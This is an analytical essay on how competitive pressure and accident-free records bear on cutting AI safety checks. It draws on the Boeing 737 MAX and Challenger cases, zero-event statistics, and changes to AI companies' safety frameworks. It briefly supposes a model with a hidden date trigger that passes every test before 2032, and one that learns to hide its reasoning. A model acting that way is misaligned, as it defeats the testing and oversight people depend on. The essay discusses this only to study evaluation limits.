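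The Democratic majority's staff on the House Transportation Committee concluded that production pressure at Boeing had jeopardized public safety. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reprints the finding, which refers to "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo. A committee member said in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* that senior managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the plane's certification complied with the rules, which would mean the rules allowed a plane in which one bad sensor could set off a fatal dive.

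Competition explains very well why Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new plane. It explains less well why Boeing relied on one sensor, because using a second sensor already on the plane would have been a much smaller sacrifice than designing a new plane. The two choices may still be connected, because once Boeing had planned around avoiding simulator training, anything that might make regulators require it threatened the whole program. The first concession to a rival can therefore make later safety measures seem more disruptive than they would have been at the start.

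Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an existing design to make the A320neo, so neither the rivalry nor the reuse of an old plane made the crashes inevitable.

### What it means to say that competition compels

Competition does not compel developers to skip checks, if "compel" means that none can resist. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and remained in business. Large airlines went through deregulation with no visible loss of safety, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model even selfish firms hold back when the danger they share is large enough.

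The evidence fits better if "compel" means that resisting hurts a company, as it did when the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models. How much it hurts also depends on decisions that people can change. Unions, compensation laws and government contracts all weakened the link between earnings targets and injuries. Rivals matter too, and some safety frameworks now take them into account. Axios reports that Anthropic revised its framework so that its promise to delay a dangerous model applies only while it believes it has a significant lead. Similarly, in the simple race model, a team with a larger lead can take more safety precautions.

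Managers can also use competition as an excuse for something they wanted to do anyway. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. Several chief executives spoke in favor of a slower pace in September 2026, which is some evidence against him, but they risk little by supporting a slowdown that nobody has yet imposed. Warnings about danger can also serve a company's interests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big American companies are warning of the risks just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business.

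If competition is the real reason a company shortens a test, and not an excuse, the company should lengthen the test again when it has a comfortable lead. It should also welcome a rule that delays it and its rivals equally, although it might reasonably oppose one that is badly written or that some rivals could ignore. Before it shortens the test, it should be able to say how many weeks it would otherwise lose, how it expects that delay to hurt the company, and which dangers the shorter test could miss.

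## What a period without accidents does and does not show

Suppose a company shortens a safety test to keep up with a rival, and its next 20 models cause no disaster. The manager who shortened the test can then argue that the longer version was unnecessary. The 20 releases are at least weak evidence for this, since a disaster would have been evidence against it. The more likely the company was to avoid disaster even if the shorter test was dangerous, the weaker that evidence is.

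When disasters are rare, a company that shortens its safety tests is still very likely to avoid one over a series of releases. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000 per release with a long test and 1 in 100 with a short one. A company that keeps the long test has a 98% chance of completing 20 releases without a disaster. A company that switches to the short test takes ten times the risk on each release but still has an 82% chance of the same clean record.

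### The rule of three

Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has gone well every time. As keyhole surgery spread, some claimed that none of their patients had died or had complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, of a rule that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If something has not happened in *n* cases, its probability in each case could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

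If each release has a probability *p* of disaster, the probability of *n* releases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If *p* were higher, the chance of at least one disaster by now would be more than 95%, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper limit on *p*.

After 30 releases without an accident, the upper limit on the accident risk is still 10% per release, at 95% confidence. NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions before Challenger, which put the limit at about 12% per mission. A company would need about 3,000 releases without an accident to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000.

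People who treat the limit as a best guess will be too pessimistic. With a risk of 2.3% per release, a company would get through 30 releases without a disaster about half the time, so 2.3% is a more reasonable middle estimate than the 10% limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several of these limits. Treating limits as estimates can also distort priorities. A danger that a company has tracked for only ten releases gets a limit of 30%, so the company might move staff to it from a better-known danger that is actually larger.

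*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts be "candid" instead of "conservative". They should start from everything they know about a danger, update that knowledge with the accident-free record, and use the full range of possibilities that results, not just the upper limit.

### How much 20 clean releases should change a belief

Suppose a company drops a check and its staff can't agree on whether the check mattered. They give even odds that it was unnecessary, and the risk of a disaster without it is 1 in 1,000 per release, or that it was important, and the risk is now 1 in 50. The next 20 releases cause no disaster.

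If the risk per release is 1 in 1,000, the probability of 20 releases without an accident is 0.999²⁰, or 98%. If the risk is 1 in 50, which would mean the check was important, the probability is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the check was important is now 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.98), or about 40%, down from 50%. The estimated risk of the next release has fallen from 1.05% to 0.87%.

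| Clean releases | Upper limit by the rule of three | Chance of this record if the risk is 1 in 50 | Probability that the risk is 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 15% | 67% | 41% |
| 50 | 6% | 36% | 28% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% | 13% |
| 150 | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A company that releases ten models a year would need 15 years to bring the probability down to 5%.

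The result also depends on what people believed at the start. Someone who was already 90% sure that the check was unnecessary would be 93% sure after 20 clean releases. They held most of that confidence before the company dropped the check, so a manager who cites the clean record should also be able to defend the original 90%.

### When the next model is different

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability. AI releases don't meet that condition very well. A company may have released 30 models, but perhaps only three of them resemble the next one in what they can do and how much access people give them. After three releases without an accident, the exact 95% upper limit on the chance of an accident per release is 63%.

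Earlier models may have been too weak to cause a disaster, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 about the areas it tracked. Stronger models can also fail in new ways. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) discusses failures that are too rare for testers to find by random sampling but can become much more likely when conditions change. One example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model could pass every test run before then. Hilton thinks that examining a model's internal workings is a more promising approach to this problem than watching its behavior.

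Attackers also choose when to act, so a year without a successful attack may mean only that attacking wasn't yet worth the effort. Rehberger complains, and Willison agrees, that AI vendors mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security. As companies let software agents handle more money and data, attackers have more reason to try, and the earlier period without attacks becomes less relevant.

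However, a release is more like millions of trials than one, because millions of people use the model and the company can learn a lot from their experience. If 10 million conversations pass without a certain harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the harm's rate at 3 in 10 million conversations. For common, visible harms, such as bad advice on a routine question, this can be very strong evidence that a check is excessive.

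A period without accidents is much weaker evidence about disasters than about common failures. Conversations with the same model aren't independent, since one newly discovered trick might work in all of them. Short conversations also reveal little about an agent that works alone for days. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks match real use in kind and length. Experience after release is likewise most useful for judging uses of the same kind and length.

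### Harm that arrives late

Alaska Airlines last extended the interval for greasing the screw in 1996, and flight 261 crashed in January 2000. In the years between, the airline could have cited thousands of safe flights in support of the longer interval, but the screw was wearing out during those flights.

Some AI disasters would probably also take time to happen. Someone who got a model's help with a biological weapon might need months or years to build it. A thief who copied a model might wait before using it. If a training error taught a model to hide its reasoning, the consequences might appear only after people had given that model, or a successor trained partly on its output, more freedom to act.

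Recent releases can't count as clean yet, because their harms may not have had time to appear. Suppose a company has released ten models a year for three years without a disaster, but the harm it worries about takes two years to appear. Only the ten models from the first year have been out long enough to count. The upper limit on the chance of disaster per release, at 95% confidence, is then about 26%, rather than the 10% that 30 clean releases would give.

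A delay between cutting back a safety check and a disaster also makes it harder to tell which cut was to blame. By the time the disaster happens, the company may have changed the check several more times, and the managers who made the first cut may have left.

### What near misses can add

A company can also learn from near misses. Suppose that, in the earlier example, near misses are ten times as common as disasters. Each release then has a 1 in 5 chance of a near miss if the check was important, and a 1 in 100 chance if it was unnecessary. Twenty releases without a near miss would lower the probability that the check was important from 50% to 1.4%, whereas twenty without a disaster lowered it only to about 40%.

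A lack of reported near misses is evidence of safety only if staff would notice near misses when they happen. If they notice one in ten, the lack of reports is no better evidence than the lack of disasters. Near misses also have to come from the same causes as disasters, or a company could have very few near misses and still be in danger.

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report, used near misses to settle a disagreement that the flight record couldn't. Working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Twenty-four successful flights can barely distinguish these estimates. Someone who initially considered the two equally likely should still have given the engineers'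 figure a 44% probability after all 24 flights.

Feynman reasoned that if the risk was 1 in 100,000, NASA would have seen nothing but perfect flights. A much higher risk would soon produce troubles and near failures, as had happened. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of these failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, which Feynman took as a sign that engineers were solving the problems. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this came to a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, whereas NASA's managers claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines too.

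Feynman's method gives credit for good experience, so the drop from 13 failures to three greatly lowered his estimate. But a drop in reported near misses is good news only if people are still reporting them. Peter Madsen, the management professor who studied airlines and profit targets, also analyzed anomalies on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), people were less likely to report near misses when NASA's emphasis on safety was weak. A company that relaxes its checks may therefore see fewer reports of near misses while the actual number rises.

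### How people learn about rare dangers

People seem to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Israel to choose between gambles. Half of them read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half could press two unlabeled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, then chose one to play for real money. They typically sampled 15 times in total before choosing.

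One of the six problems resembles the choice of whether to keep a safety check. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2 points, so accepting it was like taking a precaution that is just worthwhile. Of the students who read the probabilities, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by sampling. All 12 sampling students who had seen the large loss less often than its probability would predict took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

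Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than expected. Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted 59%. A manager who learned the same way would give last year's smooth releases more weight than an older near miss.

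Small samples explain much of why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, about 392 will see a loss once or never, although the average is two. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an argument by Fox and Hadar that such sampling error accounts for the whole difference between choices based on experience and choices based on stated odds. Barron and Ursino disagree and think that people also give too little weight to the rare events they have seen. Accident records from other companies should help managers who only lack data, but may not be enough for those who also discount the data they have.

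The experiment used stakes of two cents a point, and its "rare" events had probabilities of up to 20%. It is uncertain whether people respond the same way to a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, but they would have even less experience of the bad outcome. About 98.5% of people who sampled such a gamble 15 times would never see it.

The results should also make safety researchers a little wary of their own judgment. The students who read the probabilities chose as if rare events were more likely than they were. Someone who spends their days reading about possible catastrophes could make the same mistake, while a product manager with 20 smooth launches makes the opposite one. The two could disagree about a safety check even if they had the same figures.

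Near misses can increase overconfidence when they ought to correct it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure, even though luck made the difference between the near miss and the failure.

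In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near miss made the danger feel smaller without necessarily lowering people's estimate of its probability. So a manager could state the right probability and still act as though it were lower.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* similarly observes that, until something bad happens in a workplace, most people take near misses for false alarms, and few people other than safety professionals see them as warnings.

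### Cutting again after each success

The calculations so far assume that a company relaxes a check only once, but success may encourage it to cut further. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, called this "fine-tuning". Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both try to learn from experience. Repeated success makes them more confident, so they make another small adjustment to the system. Each adjustment lowers the probability of success, and Starbuck and Milliken argue that this continues until a serious failure occurs.

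In an invented example, a company starts with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster per release and relaxes its checks after every five clean releases, doubling the risk each time. It has a 73% chance of getting through its first 30 releases without a disaster, but only a 26% chance of getting through 40. After 30 clean releases, its managers have their best record ever, but the next release carries a risk of 6.4%, 64 times the original.

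Feynman found this kind of slippage in the rules for the shuttle's engines. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failing. When blades in a fuel pump began to crack, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest point at which inspectors had found a crack. The new limit no longer included the factor of two. In later tests, blades had cracked by 1,150 seconds.

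NASA also stopped treating a crack as a failure and counted only blades that broke completely. No blade had broken, so under the new definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time, but he objected that nobody knew this well enough to rely on it.

Feynman similarly objected to the claim that the shuttle's booster seals had a "safety factor of three". Hot gas had worn away a third of a seal's radius, and in an experiment the seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. An engineer would call that a failed design, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

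The shuttle's flight software was in much better shape. An independent group tested each version the way a critical customer would, and these late tests had found unexpected errors only about six times. Some managers suggested cutting the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the program. Feynman thought NASA should resist this, because even a small change to one part of the software could cause errors in another, and users kept asking for changes. He wrote that if NASA wanted to save money, it should make fewer changes rather than test each one less thoroughly.

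His argument applies well to AI companies, which change their models much more between releases than NASA changed its software. When a test rarely finds anything, the earlier work may be good, but the next change could still cause harm.

Starbuck and Milliken's "until" is probably too strong as a general law. Measurements, an outside inspector or a near miss that people take seriously can stop the process before a disaster. Companies can also learn from success in ways that lower risk, as the engine engineers apparently did. The danger is greatest when a company's only reason for cutting another safety check is that it hasn't had an accident.

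### The argument over GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Critics called the danger exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI released a partial version and then, months later, the whole model. GPT-2 looks harmless beside later models, so the episode is a natural example for anyone who thinks AI companies have been too careful.

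OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 statement of principles, attributes the decision to an outdated theory. The company used to expect a sudden jump to human-level AI, and on that view it made sense to practice by treating current models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power." OpenAI now expects more continuous progress and prefers "iterative deployment", in which it releases each model, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next.

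OpenAI seems to have softened this passage after publishing it. In an earlier version, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called the level of caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release the model." The later version has "outsized" and "initially didn't release". The second change is more accurate, since OpenAI did release the full model that year.

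Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release and later led its policy research, praised most of the statement but objected to its account of GPT-2. Nolan quotes him as saying that OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, which was already iterative deployment. He denied that any of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. He also thought the passage shifted the burden of proof to people who raised concerns. Unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, he thought, the company would "just keep shipping".

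Brundage has the better argument about what the episode proves. The lack of a disaster after the full release is good evidence that GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous, but not that OpenAI should have known this in February 2019. The staged release was one way to find out, and it delayed the full release by some months. Waiting can be a reasonable decision even if the danger turns out to be small, and a reckless decision can also end without harm.

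However, he may have read too much into the rest of the statement. OpenAI also wrote in it that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Its later 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alarms is also evidence against his reading.

Iterative deployment depends on experience with one model being useful evidence about the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that it works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's models would always differ so little. MIRI, a research institute that expects superhuman AI to be extremely dangerous, likewise asks what OpenAI means by "continuous" in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. Progress could look smooth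 on a graph and still be too fast for people to learn much between releases.

Mowshowitz warns of serious trouble if people conclude that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was stupid without understanding exactly why it was a mistake. If the caution was excessive because GPT-2 could not do much harm, that reason applies only to weak models. Current models can do far more harm, so the GPT-2 case is no longer a useful guide to how much caution a new model needs.

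### When removing a check is justified

In the UT News article *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016), researcher Francisco Polidoro said that a period without serious errors does not justify weakening the focus on safety. That is right for most short periods, but a company that never removed a check would eventually spend its time on precautions against dangers that don't exist. Such precautions delay useful products, take staff away from better checks, and lead people to think safety rules are pointless.

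A run of releases without accidents can settle a close decision about whether to restore a check. The company described earlier gave even odds to risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, restoring the check would have been worth about $95 million per release before the clean run (the 0.95% expected reduction in risk times $10 billion). After 20 clean releases, it is worth about $77 million. The clean run is therefore a good reason to leave out a check that costs $85 million, but the company should still restore one that costs $20 million. After 150 clean and comparable releases, the check would be worth only about $10 million, and the company could reasonably do without it even at the lower cost.

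The numbers are less helpful when a disaster could kill many people or can't be undone, because the victims may never have agreed to the risk and the company can't learn from the mistake and recover. A company can sensibly relax a filter on rude language to see what happens, but not a check against biological weapons.

A better reason for removing a check is knowing why it is no longer needed. Feynman describes a good standard from rules the Federal Aviation Administration was then considering. The agency might let engines run for some time after a crack first appeared, but only if engineers had carefully analyzed the cracking with models they understood, had thoroughly tested the materials, and had experience with the conditions involved. The shuttle engine met none of these requirements. An airline that met them could have safely relaxed the rule without waiting for years of accident-free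 flights.

An AI company could meet a similar standard in several ways. Its staff could plant known faults in a model or its records, turn off the check they want to drop, and see whether the remaining checks find the faults. They could show that the check duplicates another that doesn't share its weaknesses, or that a model already has the protections the check was meant to trigger. They could also run the old test and its shorter replacement side by side for a while. If the old test keeps finding problems that the shorter one misses, the company can learn that the extra weeks were useful without waiting for a disaster.

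A company that can't get such evidence in advance can still learn from relaxing a check. It should decide beforehand which near misses would lead it to restore the check, make sure someone is looking for them, and wait long enough for delayed harm to appear before relaxing checks further. It should also start over when a new model differs greatly from the last, because the clean record then comes mostly from other models.

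## Revised safety commitments: erosion or learning?

A company that learns from experience will sometimes loosen a rule, so a looser safety framework is not in itself a sign of erosion. Barkett and colleagues would distinguish learning from normalization of risk by whether a revision follows new safety information, such as an unexpected test result, or a competitive event, such as a rival's release. Over a long series of revisions, they expect a company that is learning to qualify or strengthen its thresholds, and one that is normalizing risk to use more permissive language and put more emphasis on provisions about its rivals.

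They call this only a "partial discriminator" and leave others to apply it. One revision can follow both kinds of event, and at AI companies it usually will, because rivals release models so often. If notable releases by rivals come at random, about once a month, the chance of at least one in the 30 days before a revision is 63% (1 − e⁻¹), and the chance of at least one in the 90 days before it is 95%. Even a company that revised its framework for purely technical reasons would therefore usually seem to be reacting to a rival.

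A revision's timing relative to competitors' moves is also weak evidence of normalization, because a company that lowers its safeguards when a rival has none may know exactly what it is giving up. It also helps to ask what reason the company gave for each revision and whether the safety information supported the change.

### Revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table draws mainly on the companies' own policies and logs of changes.

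| Date | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Full tests every three months; a sixfold buffer below each threshold | Every six months; informal forecasts | Rushed tests are worse; nobody can yet predict the buffer | Safety: a review of its own lapses |
| March 2025, Anthropic | A promise to define the next level's tests in advance | No such promise; a new threshold for help to state weapons programs | The promise added "unnecessary complexity" | No event named |
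| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion among the tracked risks | Persuasion dropped; safeguards adjustable if a rival releases a high-risk model; more on misaligned models | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most | Safety: more capable models. Competitive: pressure to release quickly |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard leaves out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Leaves out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Theft by staff adds little to the risks in question | The standard first applied to a model later that month |
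| February 2026, Anthropic | "We will pause training" until the required security is in place | Delays only under conditions that depend on rivals | One company's pause may not make the world safer | Safety: a threshold had become harder to rule out. Competitive: two Google releases |
| April 2026, Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no say over outside reviewers | The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | None given | No event named |
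| July 2026, Anthropic | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted Risk Reports | At least 200 employees do; Anthropic must disclose every redaction | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | No event named |

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. Several revisions tightened one rule while loosening another.

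The May 2025 change fits neither half of the test, because the nearest event was Anthropic's own deadline, not safety information or a move by a rival. Anthropic narrowed its security standard less than three weeks before first having to meet it. The company argued that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That argument is reasonable, and Anthropic could have made it a year earlier.

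Deadlines can also make companies tighten their rules. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its first framework, which it had called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI promised a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for reducing them in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The press focused on what OpenAI had loosened. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) headlined the treatment of mass manipulation. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) led with the new clause on competitors and attributed the clause to growing pressure to release models quickly.

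Under that clause, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without similar protection. The Future of Life Institute lists three conditions. The change must not raise the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, and OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and explain why it believes they are.

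If two companies had such a clause and both followed it, neither could lower its safeguards first, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But if a third company with no framework released a dangerous model without safeguards, the other two could then reduce their own safeguards to slightly more than none. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it is the hardest of the three to check, because it holds only if people who want to misuse AI can already get everything they need from the third company's model.

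The clause is about rivals, so a competitive motive explains it better than any test result could. The rest of the revision is more mixed. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The old "Critical" threshold had covered content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interest. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that much of the answer to persuasive AI has to come from society, but disagreed that this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The old framework had one sentence on alignment, while the new one gives a prominent place to the risk that a misaligned model does harm inside the company before release. This is partly why AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better".

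AI Lab Watch also complained that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Coggins and colleagues (2025), whom Barkett and colleagues cite, go further in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sort the framework's provisions by whether they demand, encourage, allow or refuse an action.

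The Future of Life Institute's summary of the framework gives some support to that title. Most thresholds are verbal descriptions with no clear link to a test score. The safeguards against misuse and misalignment are examples rather than requirements. A board committee can reverse the leadership's decisions but is not required to.

A guarantee is a high standard, though, and OpenAI has sometimes acted on the framework when it would have been easier not to. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had come to only the night before.

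### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if its models reached the next level of danger before it had adequate protections, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms. Under the version in force in 2025, if a model in training matched one that already needed stronger security, Anthropic would still pause training until it had that security.

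The February 2026 rewrite kept a commitment to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can show they have contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match them. Neither situation applies if competitors are close behind and even one is careless or secretive. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

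In defending the change, Anthropic credited the old policy with pushing staff to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But it said the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that the highest level of security in a RAND report, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" for anyone.

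Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose, and it openly changed the promise instead.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes another argument for the rewrite, from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure. This is the best argument for the rewrite, because a promise that is too hard to keep can undermine the tests that are supposed to trigger it. It is also an insider's account of production pressure on safety tests, from someone defending the company.

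The timing is consistent with both erosion and learning. On February 10, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds. On February 12, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think reasoning mode, and a week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic published its revised safety commitments on February 24, during a dispute with the Defense Department that Axios also described.

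Anthropic said it gave up the promise because of a "collective action problem", in which one developer pauses while less careful ones move ahead. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was responding to how competition might affect it later.

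A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. In 2026 Anthropic moved the same idea into the introduction and an appendix of its own. Barkett and colleagues predicted this kind of entrenchment under normalization.

Competition was therefore a main reason for dropping the promise, by Anthropic's own account. But this doesn't show that the company had stopped noticing the risk. Anthropic repealed the promise openly, and the public Risk Reports that came with the repeal make later changes harder to hide.

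Gallagher, who writes about the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, objects to a less visible step that Anthropic took shortly before California's law took effect. To comply with the law, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The detailed policy stayed voluntary, so Anthropic could drop the pause without changing the legally enforceable document. Anthropic says it wants the voluntary policy to focus on the gravest risks and to handle legal duties elsewhere. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal purposes, although OpenAI (2026) still describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its practice.

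### The threshold for automating AI research

A less noticed change in Anthropic's policy looks more like erosion. Until February 2026, the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. A model that crossed it needed stronger security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic found this threshold harder to rule out on February 10, but judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it.

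The policy no longer has an entry-level threshold. The rewrite two weeks later referred instead to AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. That condition is harder to meet, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. In July, Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools.

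Anthropic gave a reason for each clarification. It wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may well not accelerate. The July version also has a second trigger, which a model meets if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Before the rewrite, Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. Those reports cover much of what the old rule required.

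Even so, after the evidence showed models getting closer to the threshold, Anthropic moved the threshold further away or chose the reading of it that was harder to meet, three times in under five months. This is the closest parallel in these policies to NASA raising its limits for seal damage as the damage got worse. The first change followed new safety information, so it would count as learning if judged by timing alone. That is a serious gap in the test, because a company can respond to a warning by moving the threshold.

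Anthropic published the later changes in a list of clarifications and called the April ones "minor". It has defended each change separately, but it has not argued in its log that their combined effect is acceptable, though it may have done so elsewhere. Whether this was an open repeal or erosion depends on that argument.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for summer 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

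For the index, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, up to June 3, 2026. They used mostly public documents, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators and averaged the experts' grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Previous grade, winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
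|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

Of the four companies that the institute accuses of retreat, one had its grade fall by one step, one had its grade rise by one step, and two kept the same grade. These results don't refute the accusation, because the grades cover much more than pledges to pause, and the institute has added two indicators and one reviewer since the last edition. But the grades are also not a good measure of how far the pledges weakened.

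The institute is also an advocate that has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. When its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results, he said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Mistral, which came last, replied that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers build in the safety controls themselves.

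One reviewer, Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what the policies allow. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and OpenAI may not use its clause on rivals if doing so raises the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own texts do support the narrower finding about pledges.

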